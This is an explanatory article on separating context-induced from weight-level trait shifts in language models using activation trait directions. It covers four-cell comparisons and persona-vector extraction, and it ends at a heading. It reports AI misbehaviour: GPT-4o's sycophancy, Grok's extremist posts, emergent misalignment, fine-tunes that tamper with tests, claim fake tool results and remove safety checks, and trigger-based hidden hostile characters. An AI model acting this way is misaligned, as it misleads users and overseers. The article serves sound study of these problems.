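# Using trait directions to tell context-induced from weight-level character shifts in language models

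## Trait shifts in language models and the two places they can come from

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on language models, and each has a recognisable manner, such as curt, polite, cautious or eager to please. Researchers call a lasting feature of that manner a trait. Traits sometimes shift, as when a model that used to correct its users begins to flatter them, or a polite one turns hostile. The cause may be the text that the model is responding to or a change to the model itself, and the two can look the same from outside. One way to tell them apart is to measure the trait from the numbers that the model computes as it processes text, along what researchers call a trait direction.

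Suppose a furniture retailer's customer-support model has answered politely for a year. One Tuesday, a customer asks where her refund is, and the model replies that the refund policy is in plain English and that she might try reading it. Other customers complain of similar replies. Over the previous weekend, engineers had replaced the model with a version trained further on several thousand transcripts from human support staff, some of whom had been short with customers. On Monday, a manager had rewritten the instructions the model receives before every conversation and told it to be firmer with people who want their money back. The customer had also been swearing at the model for twenty messages. Any of these, or a combination, could have caused the hostility.

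### Weights, context and activations

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how it turns the text it receives into a prediction. Their values are set by training. A developer first trains the model on a very large body of text and then trains it further to behave as an assistant. Further training of an existing model is called fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company fine-tunes ChatGPT. The model first learns from a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Each saved version of the weights is a checkpoint, and the retailer's engineers had replaced one checkpoint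 with another. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, whatever a customer writes to the model.

Everything else reaches the model as text. Chat software gives each message one of three roles, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training. The system prompt holds the operator's standing instructions, which the user does not see. Lambert's example tells the model to always answer in the style of a pirate, but operators more often use the system prompt to supply the date or correct behaviour they dislike. The user role holds what the person types, and the assistant role holds the model's replies. The software joins all of this into one long sequence, called the model's context. Earlier turns, or the conversation history, are included again with each new message, so an insult from twenty messages ago can still affect a reply.

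Lambert writes the model's prediction as $P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, the probability of the next token $x_t$ (a word or a fragment of one) given all the tokens before it. Two things in that expression can change. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the weights, and the tokens to the right of the bar are the context. If a hostile reply was improbable last week and is probable today, then the weights have changed, or the context has, or both. (The settings that control how much chance enters the choice of each token can alter replies too, but an operator can simply look those up.)

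A language model passes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen, before making a prediction. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The weights stay the same whatever the model reads, while the activations depend on the input. A checkpoint given the same text twice computes the same activations, apart from rounding. Changing a sentence of the system prompt changes them, and so does further fine-tuning. Activations therefore carry traces of both possible causes, which makes them useful to examine, but it is easy to mistake one cause for the other.

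The retailer's model was polite for a year partly because of its default assistant persona, the character that a chat model shows when nothing in the prompt asks for another. Developers build this character in fine-tuning. Lambert calls the part of that work that deals with personality "character training" and contrasts this change to the weights with typing "Acting as a burnt out employee" in front of a request, which changes only the context. Long, emotionally heavy conversations can also move a model away from its default without anyone asking for a new character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) define a persona as a consistent quality of a model's responses that results from "its training process and context".

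### Why the cause matters

In a context-induced shift, the trait changes with the context while the weights stay the same, so removing the context ends the shift. If the manager's new instructions made the retailer's model hostile, restoring the old ones makes it civil again. In a weight-level shift, the trait changes between checkpoints that receive the same context, so the shift can appear anywhere the new checkpoint is used. If the retailer also uses that checkpoint for its e-mail desk and staff helpline, the hostility will appear there too whenever the incoming text elicits it. Fixing this requires retraining the model or going back to the earlier version.

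Mistaking the source of a trait shift leads engineers to the wrong fix. If one bad sentence in the prompt is making a sound model hostile, engineers who retrain the model lose weeks and leave the sentence in place. If the hostility comes from the weights, editing the prompt may improve the replies for a while, but the model will be hostile again in the first product that lacks the new wording.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT‑4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that caused a weight-level shift and made the model markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the 27th OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to soften the effect, and on Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy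 in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public statement on the update, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI attributed GPT‑4o's sycophancy to training. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and outsiders cannot verify it because GPT‑4o's weights are not public. The company also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse in some cases. Memory reaches the model as context, so the shift may not have come from the weights alone.

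In a contrasting case, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler on the social network X in July 2025 and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt that led the bot to mirror the tone of posts on X, including extremist ones, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The faulty update was active for 16 hours, and xAI described it as "independent of the underlying language model" in a statement reprinted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI responded by removing the old code, reorganising the system around it and publishing the new prompt. This is again a company's account of itself, and a company has reasons to prefer blaming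 the prompt rather than the model.

Weight-level shifts are more serious because fine-tuning can spread a trait far beyond the subject of the training data. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT‑4o on 6,000 programming tasks answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming. Broad misbehaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues reproduced it with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The retailer's engineers meant to teach their model how staff handle refunds, but they cannot assume that training on rude transcripts made it rude only about refunds.

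### What replies alone leave open

The obvious way to investigate is to ask the model questions and read its answers. The first obstacle is that a model picks its tokens partly at random, so the same question can get a polite reply now and a hostile one later. Suppose the retailer's new checkpoint is hostile in one reply out of 200. A tester who asks it 44 questions once each, the number in Wang and colleagues' main misalignment test, has about an 80% chance ($0.995^{44}$) of seeing no hostile replies. It takes roughly 600 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A website that sends out 10,000 replies a day would produce about 50 hostile ones daily.

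More samples do not help if the questions don't test for the trait that shifted. Before the GPT‑4o launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in a comparison test seemed to like it, but none of the company's pre-deployment tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway. Wang and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned GPT‑4o on examples of cheating at programming tasks, where the answers tampered with the tests instead of solving the problem. The model scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but on other questions it was more likely to claim results from tools it did not have and to remove safety checks that stood in the way of its objective.

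People can misidentify the cause of a trait shift even when they have many replies to examine. When ChatGPT began flattering its users, observers suspected a change in its system prompt, as MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* noted at the time, but OpenAI later attributed the flattery to training. OpenAI's change to the prompt on the Sunday night did reduce the sycophancy, but that didn't show that the earlier prompt had caused it, because an instruction can suppress a trait that came from training.

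OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT‑5.1. The habit was concentrated among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality, which works through a system prompt. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, making goblins nearly eighty times as frequent per response there as elsewhere. The prompt did boost the habit, but OpenAI also found that mentions had grown during training by almost the same proportion in samples without it. A reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style had also rewarded creature words, and the preference had spread to the model's general behaviour. GPT‑5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did.

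OpenAI was able to settle that question from outputs alone because it had the successive checkpoints, could run them with and without the prompt, and was looking for a word that a computer can count. Hostility and sycophancy are harder to count because someone has to judge each reply, and a model can drift some way towards either trait before any single reply is clearly hostile or sycophantic.

Researchers hope that measuring a model's activations will help with this. The measurement is a number, whereas replies are often judged only yes or no, and it might change before behaviour does. Wang and colleagues found an internal signal they called the "toxic persona" latent and tracked it in models they had fine-tuned on mixtures of good and bad data. It rose substantially when only 5% of the data was bad, while the score on the misalignment test was still 0%. The test first detected misalignment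 at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Among the models they examined, the latent's average rise on a single prompt was enough to separate the misaligned models from the rest.

The result is suggestive because misbehaviour did appear as the share of bad data grew. Without that, a signal that rises while the model still behaves well could just as easily be a false alarm. Wang and colleagues also point out that their case was easy, because they knew which misbehaviour to look for, an automatic grader could readily spot it, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. The retailer's engineers would also know which trait to look for, but faint hostility spread over a few thousand mixed transcripts is harder to detect than recommendations to rob a bank.

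The same latent also activates strongly on jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules), especially those that ask the model to adopt a persona. Jailbreaks don't change the model's weights. If the retailer's engineers measured high activation during the refund conversation, they would have good reason to think something was pushing the model towards hostility, but they wouldn't know whether it was the manager's instructions, the customer's swearing or the weekend's fine-tune. To find out, they would have to vary the context with the weights fixed, then vary the weights with the context fixed.

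## Context effects, weight effects and their interaction

The retailer's engineers have two checkpoints, last week's and this week's, and two sets of instructions, the old ones and the manager's. If they put the same customer questions to all four combinations and score the replies for hostility, they can separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of the fine-tuning. They can also find out whether the two together had an effect that neither had alone.

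### Four measurements

Let $T(w, c)$ stand for how strongly a model expresses a trait when its weights are $w$ and its context is $c$. Replies vary with the question and with chance, so $T$ has to be an average:

$$T(w,c) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w(\cdot \mid c,\,x)}\,[\,z(y)\,]$$

Here $x$ is a question from a fixed test set, $y$ is a reply the checkpoint writes to it, and $z(y)$ is the reply's score. If $z$ is 1 for a hostile reply and 0 for any other, $T$ is the rate of hostile replies. If $z$ is instead the projection of the model's activations along a trait direction, $T$ is the average projection. The variable $c$ includes only the context that stays the same across questions, such as the system prompt and any earlier conversation.

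Write $w_0$ and $w_1$ for the old and new weights, $c_0$ for a neutral prompt (one with no instruction, persona or history meant to elicit the trait) and $c_1$ for the context under test. Three differences matter:

- The context effect on the old weights is $T(w_0,c_1) - T(w_0,c_0)$.
- The weight effect under the neutral prompt is $T(w_1,c_0) - T(w_0,c_0)$.
- The interaction is $[T(w_1,c_1) - T(w_0,c_1)] - [T(w_1,c_0) - T(w_0,c_0)]$, the amount by which the weight effect changes when the context does.

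The context effect, the weight effect and the interaction add up to the whole change from the old model under the neutral prompt to the new model in the test context. Suppose the retailer's old checkpoint is never hostile under the old instructions and is hostile in 4% of replies under the manager's new ones, while the new checkpoint is hostile in 3% and 20%. The context effect is then 4 points, the weight effect 3 points and the interaction 13, so most of the hostility appears only when the new instructions and new weights are combined. An engineer who tested each change separately and added the effects would have expected about 7%.

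Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison of this kind in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, using Qwen3-4B, a small model with public weights. They fine-tuned it, with no system prompt, to accept harmful requests. Then they tested the original and fine-tuned checkpoints in three contexts: no system prompt, a "safety" prompt telling the model to refuse anything harmful, and a "malicious" prompt telling it to accept everything. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each checkpoint accepted.

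| | No system prompt | Safety prompt | Malicious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0 | 0 | 76.1 |
| Fine-tuned weights | 100 | 26.2 | 100 |
| Weight effect (points) | 100 | 26.2 | 23.9 |

The same fine-tune thus had an effect of 100, 26.2 or 23.9 points, depending on the context. The context effects varied as much. The malicious prompt raised the original checkpoint's score by 76.1 points and left the fine-tuned one's unchanged, while the safety prompt left the original's unchanged and lowered the fine-tuned one's by 73.8 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that an instruction constrains a model's default behaviour without fully overriding it. The experiment covered only one model and one fine-tune. Both prompts also told the model to answer with the single word ACCEPT or REFUSE, so the figures measure what it agreed to, not what it would have written.

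A ceiling effect limits the 23.9-point rise under the malicious prompt. The original checkpoint already accepted 76.1% of harmful requests under that prompt, and the fine-tuned checkpoint accepted all of them. Fine-tuning may have pushed the model just as hard in this context as in the others, but the percentages couldn't have shown it. Under the safety prompt, the rise of 26.2 points left plenty of room for a larger one, and the instruction held the fine-tuned checkpoint back. There is a floor effect in that column, however, because the original checkpoint accepted no harmful requests with or without the safety prompt. The table therefore can't show whether the prompt made the original checkpoint still more reluctant.

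A finer measure avoids some of this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compares the log-probabilities the model gives to a misaligned and an aligned answer to the same question. The difference between them can change while the rate of misaligned replies stays near zero. It also doesn't depend on an automatic judge, which in that paper gave only about ten distinct scores. A projection also changes by degrees, which is one reason to include activation readings as well as rates in the four cells.

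### Four outcomes

With some invented hostility rates, in per cent, the possible results look like this:

| Outcome | Old weights, neutral prompt | Old weights, test context | New weights, neutral prompt | New weights, test context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Context-induced only | 1 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Weight-level everywhere | 1 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Conditional weight-level | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 |

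A tester who compares the checkpoints only under a neutral prompt sees the first and third columns of figures, which differ only when a weight-level shift appears everywhere. They match for a harmless update, a bad prompt and a conditional weight-level shift, in which the new weights produce hostile behavior only in certain contexts. The test therefore can't tell these three cases apart, and the conditional shift is the dangerous one to miss. To distinguish it from a bad prompt, the tester also has to run the old checkpoint in the context where the trouble appeared, which gives the second column.

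Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give useful terms for the conditional case in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. A model's character is the disposition it has learned, and its persona is the behaviour it displays in a given context. A model can acquire a hostile character while its persona stays polite under ordinary prompts, and the researchers trained models to behave this way until a trigger phrase appeared.

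Results often mix the two kinds of shift. Qwen3-4B had a weight-level shift in all three contexts, but it also had a large context-induced shift under the malicious prompt before fine-tuning. The claim that a weight-level shift appears everywhere covers only the contexts tested, and three system prompts are very few. It may also matter that the fine-tuning used no system prompt, since the weight effect was largest in that condition.

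A weight-level shift can also be obvious under a neutral prompt but weak in the deployed product, because an instruction in the product's prompt suppresses it. OpenAI's emergency system prompt partly did this with ChatGPT's sycophancy. A company that tested only the product with its patched prompt could wrongly conclude that the checkpoint was sound.

### Cases that strain the definitions

Under these definitions, every token the checkpoint receives counts as context, whoever put it there. This settles some awkward cases, sometimes in ways that someone looking at a chat window wouldn't expect.

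Suppose an operator edits a hidden system prompt and the same question then gets a colder answer. This is a context-induced shift, because the edit changed the tokens but not the weights. To an outside tester, who sees only the question and the reply, the context looks unchanged, so the model itself seems to have changed. Because the tester cannot hold the context $c$ fixed, they can establish that the product changed but cannot determine the cause from the chat window alone.

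People can make the same mistake with persistent memory, because the shift lasts. A chatbot may become sycophantic towards one user and stay that way across hundreds of conversations without any change to its weights, because the software keeps inserting saved notes about that user into the context. If deleting the notes ends the sycophancy, it was context-induced. However, if the company later trains a new checkpoint on the saved conversations, that training can produce a weight-level shift.

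A changed chat template is harder to spot, because people don't usually think of it as an instruction. The template is the fixed pattern of markers that the software puts around each message before passing it to the model. Templates differ even when the system prompt is empty. Zhao and colleagues show that Qwen3-4B's template then omits the system turn, while the template for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still includes a header with a date. If the retailer's new checkpoint came with a new template, the engineers changed the context and the weights at the same time. They can check for this by comparing the final token sequences rather than the typed text. Nadaf made a similar check in an experiment that needed identical replies in two contexts, using a hash, a short code computed from the tokens. If the new checkpoint was trained only with the new template, the engineers should run both templates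 on both checkpoints, because an unfamiliar format can itself alter behaviour.

A model that was always hostile in one context can appear to have been changed by an update. Suppose a customer first writes in capital letters the day after an update and gets an insult, and the engineers blame the update. If the old checkpoint insults such customers just as often, there has been no weight-level shift, and the hostility comes from training that both checkpoints share. Similarly, anyone who tested only the fine-tuned checkpoint of Qwen3-4B under the malicious prompt might attribute its 100% to the fine-tune, when the original was already at 76.1%.

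An operator can also alter activations directly as the model runs, and $T(w,c)$ does not account for this. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, gave Qwen 3 32B a long conversation in which the model had come to describe itself as conscious. They then edited the internal values the model had stored for its own earlier replies. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" and the edited one always called itself a "language model". The weights and the text were the same in both conditions. Anyone who runs a model with such edits has to hold them fixed too when making comparisons, or they will attribute the edits' effect to the weights or the context.

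### Why one reading cannot identify the cause

If the engineers find a high projection along a hostility direction during the refund conversation, they can't yet blame the fine-tuning. The argument has three premises:

1. A change of context can raise the projection along the direction while the weights stay fixed.
2. A change of weights can raise the projection along the same direction while the context stays fixed.
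3. The reading is a single number, with no record of what raised it.

It follows that a high reading is compatible with a changed context, changed weights or both.

Wang and colleagues provide evidence for both of the first two premises. They found a "toxic persona" latent that is more active in misaligned fine-tunes and on jailbreaks, as well as several latents related to sarcasm, each with its own direction in activation space. In a large collection of chat logs, the three main sarcasm latents activated most strongly on instructions to act as a sarcastic assistant, which is a pure context effect. Two of the three also tended to become active when the researchers fine-tuned GPT‑4o on obviously wrong advice, which is a weight effect.

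Beckmann and Butlin point out that the second route can closely resemble steering, in which a researcher adds a multiple of the trait direction $v$ to the activations. A common fine-tuning method that needs little compute leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Training can make these weights add a constant vector $b$ to the activations whatever the input. If $b = \alpha v$ for some number $\alpha$, the fine-tune is mathematically the same as steering. Real fine-tunes could take this form, though they may be more complicated.

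For a single token, the overlap between the two causes can be exact. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider one block of a transformer, the design behind most current language models. The block first gathers information from earlier tokens, a step called attention, and then passes the result through a small network that begins by multiplying it by a weight matrix $W$. Let $A(C,x)$ be the output of attention at token $x$ when the context $C$ is present, and $A(x)$ the output when it is absent. The question is whether some change $M$ to the weights could stand in for the missing context, so that

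$$(W + M)\,A(x) = W A(C,x).$$

Subtracting $W A(x)$ from both sides leaves $M A(x) = W\,[A(C,x) - A(x)]$. As long as $A(x)$ is not zero, the smallest matrix that satisfies this is

$$M = \frac{W\,[A(C,x) - A(x)]\;A(x)^{\top}}{\lVert A(x) \rVert^{2}}.$$

Multiplying $M$ by $A(x)$ confirms this, because $A(x)^{\top}A(x)$ cancels the denominator. At that token, a block with altered weights and no context produces exactly what the original block produces with the context. Dherin and colleagues extend the proof to full stacks of blocks. The weights don't actually change when a model reads a prompt, but because the two calculations are equivalent, the output at one token cannot show, even in principle, which of them took place.

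Because $M$ depends on $x$, matching the context's effect requires a different weight change for each new token, whereas a fine-tuned checkpoint uses the same weights for every token. A real weight change and a real prompt can therefore produce the same reading on one input and different readings on others. This lets the engineers separate the two effects by running many inputs through both checkpoints, with and without the suspect context, which they could not do from a single reading. If they know that the weights were identical in two readings, any difference must come from the context, so the trait direction itself does not have to distinguish between causes.

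### Gateway features

Beckmann and Butlin offer one explanation for why a rude prompt and fine-tuning on a few thousand rude transcripts would move a model along the same direction. They propose that trait directions are "gateway features", single directions that shape behaviour in most or all contexts by controlling which of the model's existing patterns of inference are active. On this view, a model already has the patterns it needs to be hostile about many subjects. A prompt can activate them for one conversation, while fine-tuning can keep them active across conversations.

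Their main argument is based on emergent misalignment. They describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files, and the model then named Hitler as a dinner guest. Training on file deletion could hardly have taught the model to give that answer, so it must already have had the capacity to do so. They add that steering works best in a narrow band of middle layers and has almost no effect in late ones, as expected if the direction selects a path early.

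Nadaf tested the shared route more directly, in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he had the model read identical replies under two opposed system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. He extracted a small set of directions from the differences in its activations, then removed them from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. This reduced the share of misaligned replies from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing an equal number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model's activations produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of replies. So the misalignment caused by a change in weights depended on directions found entirely from a difference in context.

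This is good evidence for a shared route in that model, but it doesn't show that the route is a single direction or the only one. Nadaf removed several directions at once, and removing them after fine-tuning instead of during it reduced misalignment by only about 36%, so the fine-tuned behaviour may also depend on other routes. Removing the directions during training also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so he may have removed its ability to represent any bad character, not just misalignment.

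*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning, besides moving the model towards a darker character, also damages its ability to keep characters apart. A persona in the prompt then anchors the model's behaviour less firmly, and repeated answers under the same persona become less stable. In the two-by-two table, this would appear as a context effect that shrinks after fine-tuning. Qwen3-4B's response to the malicious prompt did shrink, from 76.1 points to zero, but the ceiling would produce that anyway. The safety prompt still moved the fine-tuned checkpoint by 73.8 points, so the model still responded to instructions.

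### The objection that everything depends on both

A sceptic may say that the distinction between context effects and weight effects is confused, because every reply depends on both and so no trait is purely one or the other. A prompt can only bring out what the weights make possible, and the same prompt can have quite different effects on different models. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) held a set of harmful answers fixed and varied how the model received them. Presenting the answers as demonstrations to follow raised broad misalignment by 30 to 32 points on one of Google's Gemini models, but several other models showed no such gap.

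The definitions ask about a change in hostility. If two checkpoints receive identical contexts and one is more hostile, the difference comes from the weights, even though the context helped to produce both results. Similarly, if a rectangle's area doubles while its height stays the same, the width must have changed. But it makes no sense to ask how much of a single rectangle's area belongs to its width, because the area depends on both sides. For the same reason, it makes no sense to ask whether a single instance of hostility is in the weights or in the context.

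The objection has force when the prompt and the weights both change, as they did at the retailer. Acceptance rises from 0% for the original Qwen3-4B with no system prompt to 100% for the fine-tuned model with the malicious prompt. If the prompt is changed first, it accounts for 76.1 points of that rise and the weights for 23.9, but if the weights are changed first, they account for all 100. Averaging the two orders gives the weights about 62 points and the prompt about 38, but that split is a convention for dividing up the effect, not a fact about the model.

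An engineer repairing the model doesn't need to divide the effect between the prompt and the weights. Removing the malicious prompt from the fine-tuned checkpoint leaves acceptance at 100%, and restoring the original weights while keeping the prompt lowers it only to 76.1%. Acceptance returns to zero only when the engineer does both. Establishing this requires measuring all four combinations of prompt and weights.

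## How a trait direction is extracted and read

To fill those four cells with projections, the retailer's engineers first need a direction for hostility. They can't reuse one from a different model unchanged, because each model family arranges its activations differently and often uses a different number of dimensions. In 2025 Chen and colleagues published an automatic procedure for finding such a direction, which they called a persona vector, from a plain-language description of the trait. The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors* reports that Anthropic tried the procedure on two open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The traits included evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and milder ones such as politeness and humour. Several other groups have since rebuilt the procedure with small variations.

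### From a description to a direction

The engineers begin with a sentence or two describing hostility towards a customer. A second language model uses the description to write pairs of system prompts, one asking for the trait and the other for its opposite, along with questions and a scoring guide. In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) used five versions of each instruction. One of their prompts for impoliteness begins "Be direct and blunt", and its counterpart asks for politeness. The choice of prompt-writing model seems to matter little. *PERSONA* (2026) compared directions built with prompts from several generators, including compact open ones, and found that they worked about equally well on Llama-3-8B.

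The target model then answers the same questions under both sets of prompts. Because the questions are the same, their subject matter should largely cancel out when the engineers compare the two sets of answers. The questions also have to allow answers that show the trait, which a request for the capital of France would not. Wu and Henriksson used 20 questions per trait. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) used 240 questions with five pairs of prompts, which gives 2,400 answers per trait.

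Models don't always follow the prompt, so another model scores every answer, usually from 0 to 100. Wu and Henriksson kept an answer only if it scored at least 50 for both the requested trait and coherence. *Neural Transparency* (2025), which rebuilt the procedure on the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, collected 400 answers and kept those that scored above 50 under the trait prompts or below 50 under the opposite prompts. This filtering can undo the benefit of shared questions. If the model refuses to be hostile about bereavement but not about late deliveries, the hostile set will contain fewer answers about bereavement, and the direction will partly reflect that difference in topic. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) avoids the problem by keeping or dropping both answers to a question together.

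Sometimes the procedure yields no usable examples. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) ran it for 53 traits on two open models. One of the models, gpt-oss-20b, refused to produce any examples when the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt. They obtained a working direction only by extracting it from a fine-tuned variant and transferring it to the original model.

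For each surviving answer $i$, the engineers record the activations at layer $\ell$ and average them over the tokens of the answer, which gives one vector $a_\ell^{(i)}$. If $S^+$ is the set of hostile answers and $S^-$ the set of polite ones, the trait direction is the difference between their means:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|S^+|}\sum_{i \in S^+} a_\ell^{(i)} \;-\; \frac{1}{|S^-|}\sum_{j \in S^-} a_\ell^{(j)}$$

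This produces a different vector at every layer, and the engineers have to choose one. In the original procedure, as Lambert describes it, they add each layer's vector to the model's activations and pick the layer where this changes behaviour most. Zeng and colleagues estimate that such an exhaustive search takes around 10 GPU-hours per trait. Wu and Henriksson skipped the search and used a layer about halfway through each model, because earlier work had found middle layers the most effective.

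The direction is computed from a difference between contexts, while the weights stay fixed. Using it to look for a weight-level shift therefore assumes that fine-tuning moves a model in the same direction as a prompt does. Nadaf's experiments support that assumption for one model and one kind of misbehaviour, but the retailer's engineers would be extending it to another case.

### Projecting an activation

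Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers each, and its hostile answers averaged $(3, 1)$ and its polite ones $(1, 1)$. The difference is $(2, 0)$, and dividing by its length gives the unit direction $(1, 0)$. The reading $r$ for any new activation $h$ is its projection along that direction:

$$r = \hat{v}^{\top} h, \qquad \hat{v} = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Along the direction $(1, 0)$, an activation of $(2.5, 4)$ has a reading of $2.5 \times 1 + 4 \times 0 = 2.5$. To know whether that is high, the engineers need a baseline. If last week's checkpoint gives readings with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on routine questions, the new reading is $(2.5 - 1.2)/0.5 = 2.6$ standard deviations above normal. That is unusual for one reply, but if the baseline readings follow a bell curve, about one ordinary reply in 200 will score at least as high.

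The projection discards the activation's second number, 4, which is far from the average of 1 for both the hostile and the polite answers. An activation of $(2.5, -20)$ would get the same reading. The second number may be high because the customer wrote in Spanish, or because the model is quoting her angry e-mail back to her. It could also reflect another trait, such as sarcasm, that changes how the hostility comes across.

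A trait reading keeps only one of several thousand dimensions. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found the main directions along which three models' activations varied as the models played hundreds of different characters. On ordinary chat replies, those directions together accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations. The researchers think the rest probably relates to the content and syntax of the reply. A single trait direction would normally account for less than those directions combined.

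### Before the reply or during it

Engineers can take the reading at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, or average it over the tokens of the reply. Lambert explains that a projection at the last prompt token predicts how strongly the trait will appear in the reply, so an operator could prevent a hostile answer before the model writes it. This reading also takes little compute, because the model has to process the prompt only once. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used this position in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* to look for a fondness for owls that they had trained into copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They asked the models to choose an animal and took the reading without generating an answer.

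The last prompt token is also useful for comparing checkpoints because both have processed exactly the same text up to that point. If the engineers average over replies instead, the new checkpoint's activations partly reflect its own ruder words, so the difference mixes a change in the weights with a change in the text. They can avoid this by running both checkpoints over the same finished reply, a technique known as teacher forcing.

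The last token of a chat prompt usually belongs to the template, often as part of the marker that opens the model's turn, so changing the template can directly alter a reading taken at that token. The reading also can't detect hostility that develops later, for example when the model fails to find an order number halfway through its answer.

Averaging over the reply covers all of it but can hide a brief outburst. For example, if a 200-token reply has 190 polite tokens that each read 1 and a ten-token insult whose tokens each read 9, the average is 1.4, well within the normal range for the toy model. Taking the highest reading instead would catch the insult, but the result would then depend on the single most extreme token. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that a highest-token reading separated true from false answers and positive from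 negative reviews less well than a reading at the last token of the text in all three models they tested.

The engineers have to take the baseline from the same position as the reading. Wu and Henriksson computed separate vectors from activations averaged over the prompt, activations averaged over the reply, and the activation at the last prompt token. They used the reply-average vector. The engineers could still project a last-prompt-token activation onto that vector, but they would have to compare the result with other last-prompt-token readings.

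### Why raw readings do not compare

Dividing $v$ by its length stops a reading from depending on how far apart the hostile and polite answers were, but the reading still depends on the length of the activation vector. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, where researchers usually take their readings. This total tends to grow from layer to layer. *Angular Steering* (2025) found that the length of the activation vectors rose exponentially with depth in every model tested, and at different rates even within one model family. A reading of 2.5 could therefore be a large part of an activation at an early layer and a trivial part of one at a late layer. If the engineers plotted raw hostility readings by layer, the line might climb steeply just because the activations were getting longer.

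The differences between models can be larger. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much activations varied among texts of the same class. The average variance per dimension was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B, which gives standard deviations of about 0.1 and roughly 63 to 84. In a typical dimension, a difference of 2.5 would be about 25 standard deviations in the Llama model and about 0.04 or less in the Gemma model.

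One remedy is the baseline comparison from the toy example, with $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ standing for the mean and standard deviation of ordinary readings at the same layer and token position:

$$z = \frac{r - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

Another option is to divide the reading by the length of the activation, which gives the cosine of the angle between the activation and the trait direction. For $(2.5, 4)$ the cosine is 0.53. If the second number rises from 4 to 8, the cosine falls to 0.30 while the projection stays at 2.5, so a change unrelated to the trait can look like a fall in hostility. Vo and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning had moved each model along their owl direction. They used a length because a cosine would have captured only the change in angle.

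A reading can also be reported as a position between reference points. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) takes its reference points from a positive, a negative and a neutral prompt for each trait. In the toy model, a reading of 2.5 is three-quarters of the way from the polite average of 1 to the hostile average of 3. This position is easier to interpret than 2.6 standard deviations, but the two averages depend on how extreme the prompts were.

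None of these methods measures hostility in a unit that is comparable across models. If two models each read 2.6 standard deviations above their own baselines, the readings are equally unusual for each model, but one may be mildly curt and the other abusive. A model whose tone varies very little has a small standard deviation, so a slight change in tone can produce a large $z$. The engineers can more reliably compare last week's checkpoint with this week's, using the same layer, direction and baseline.

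### The Assistant Axis

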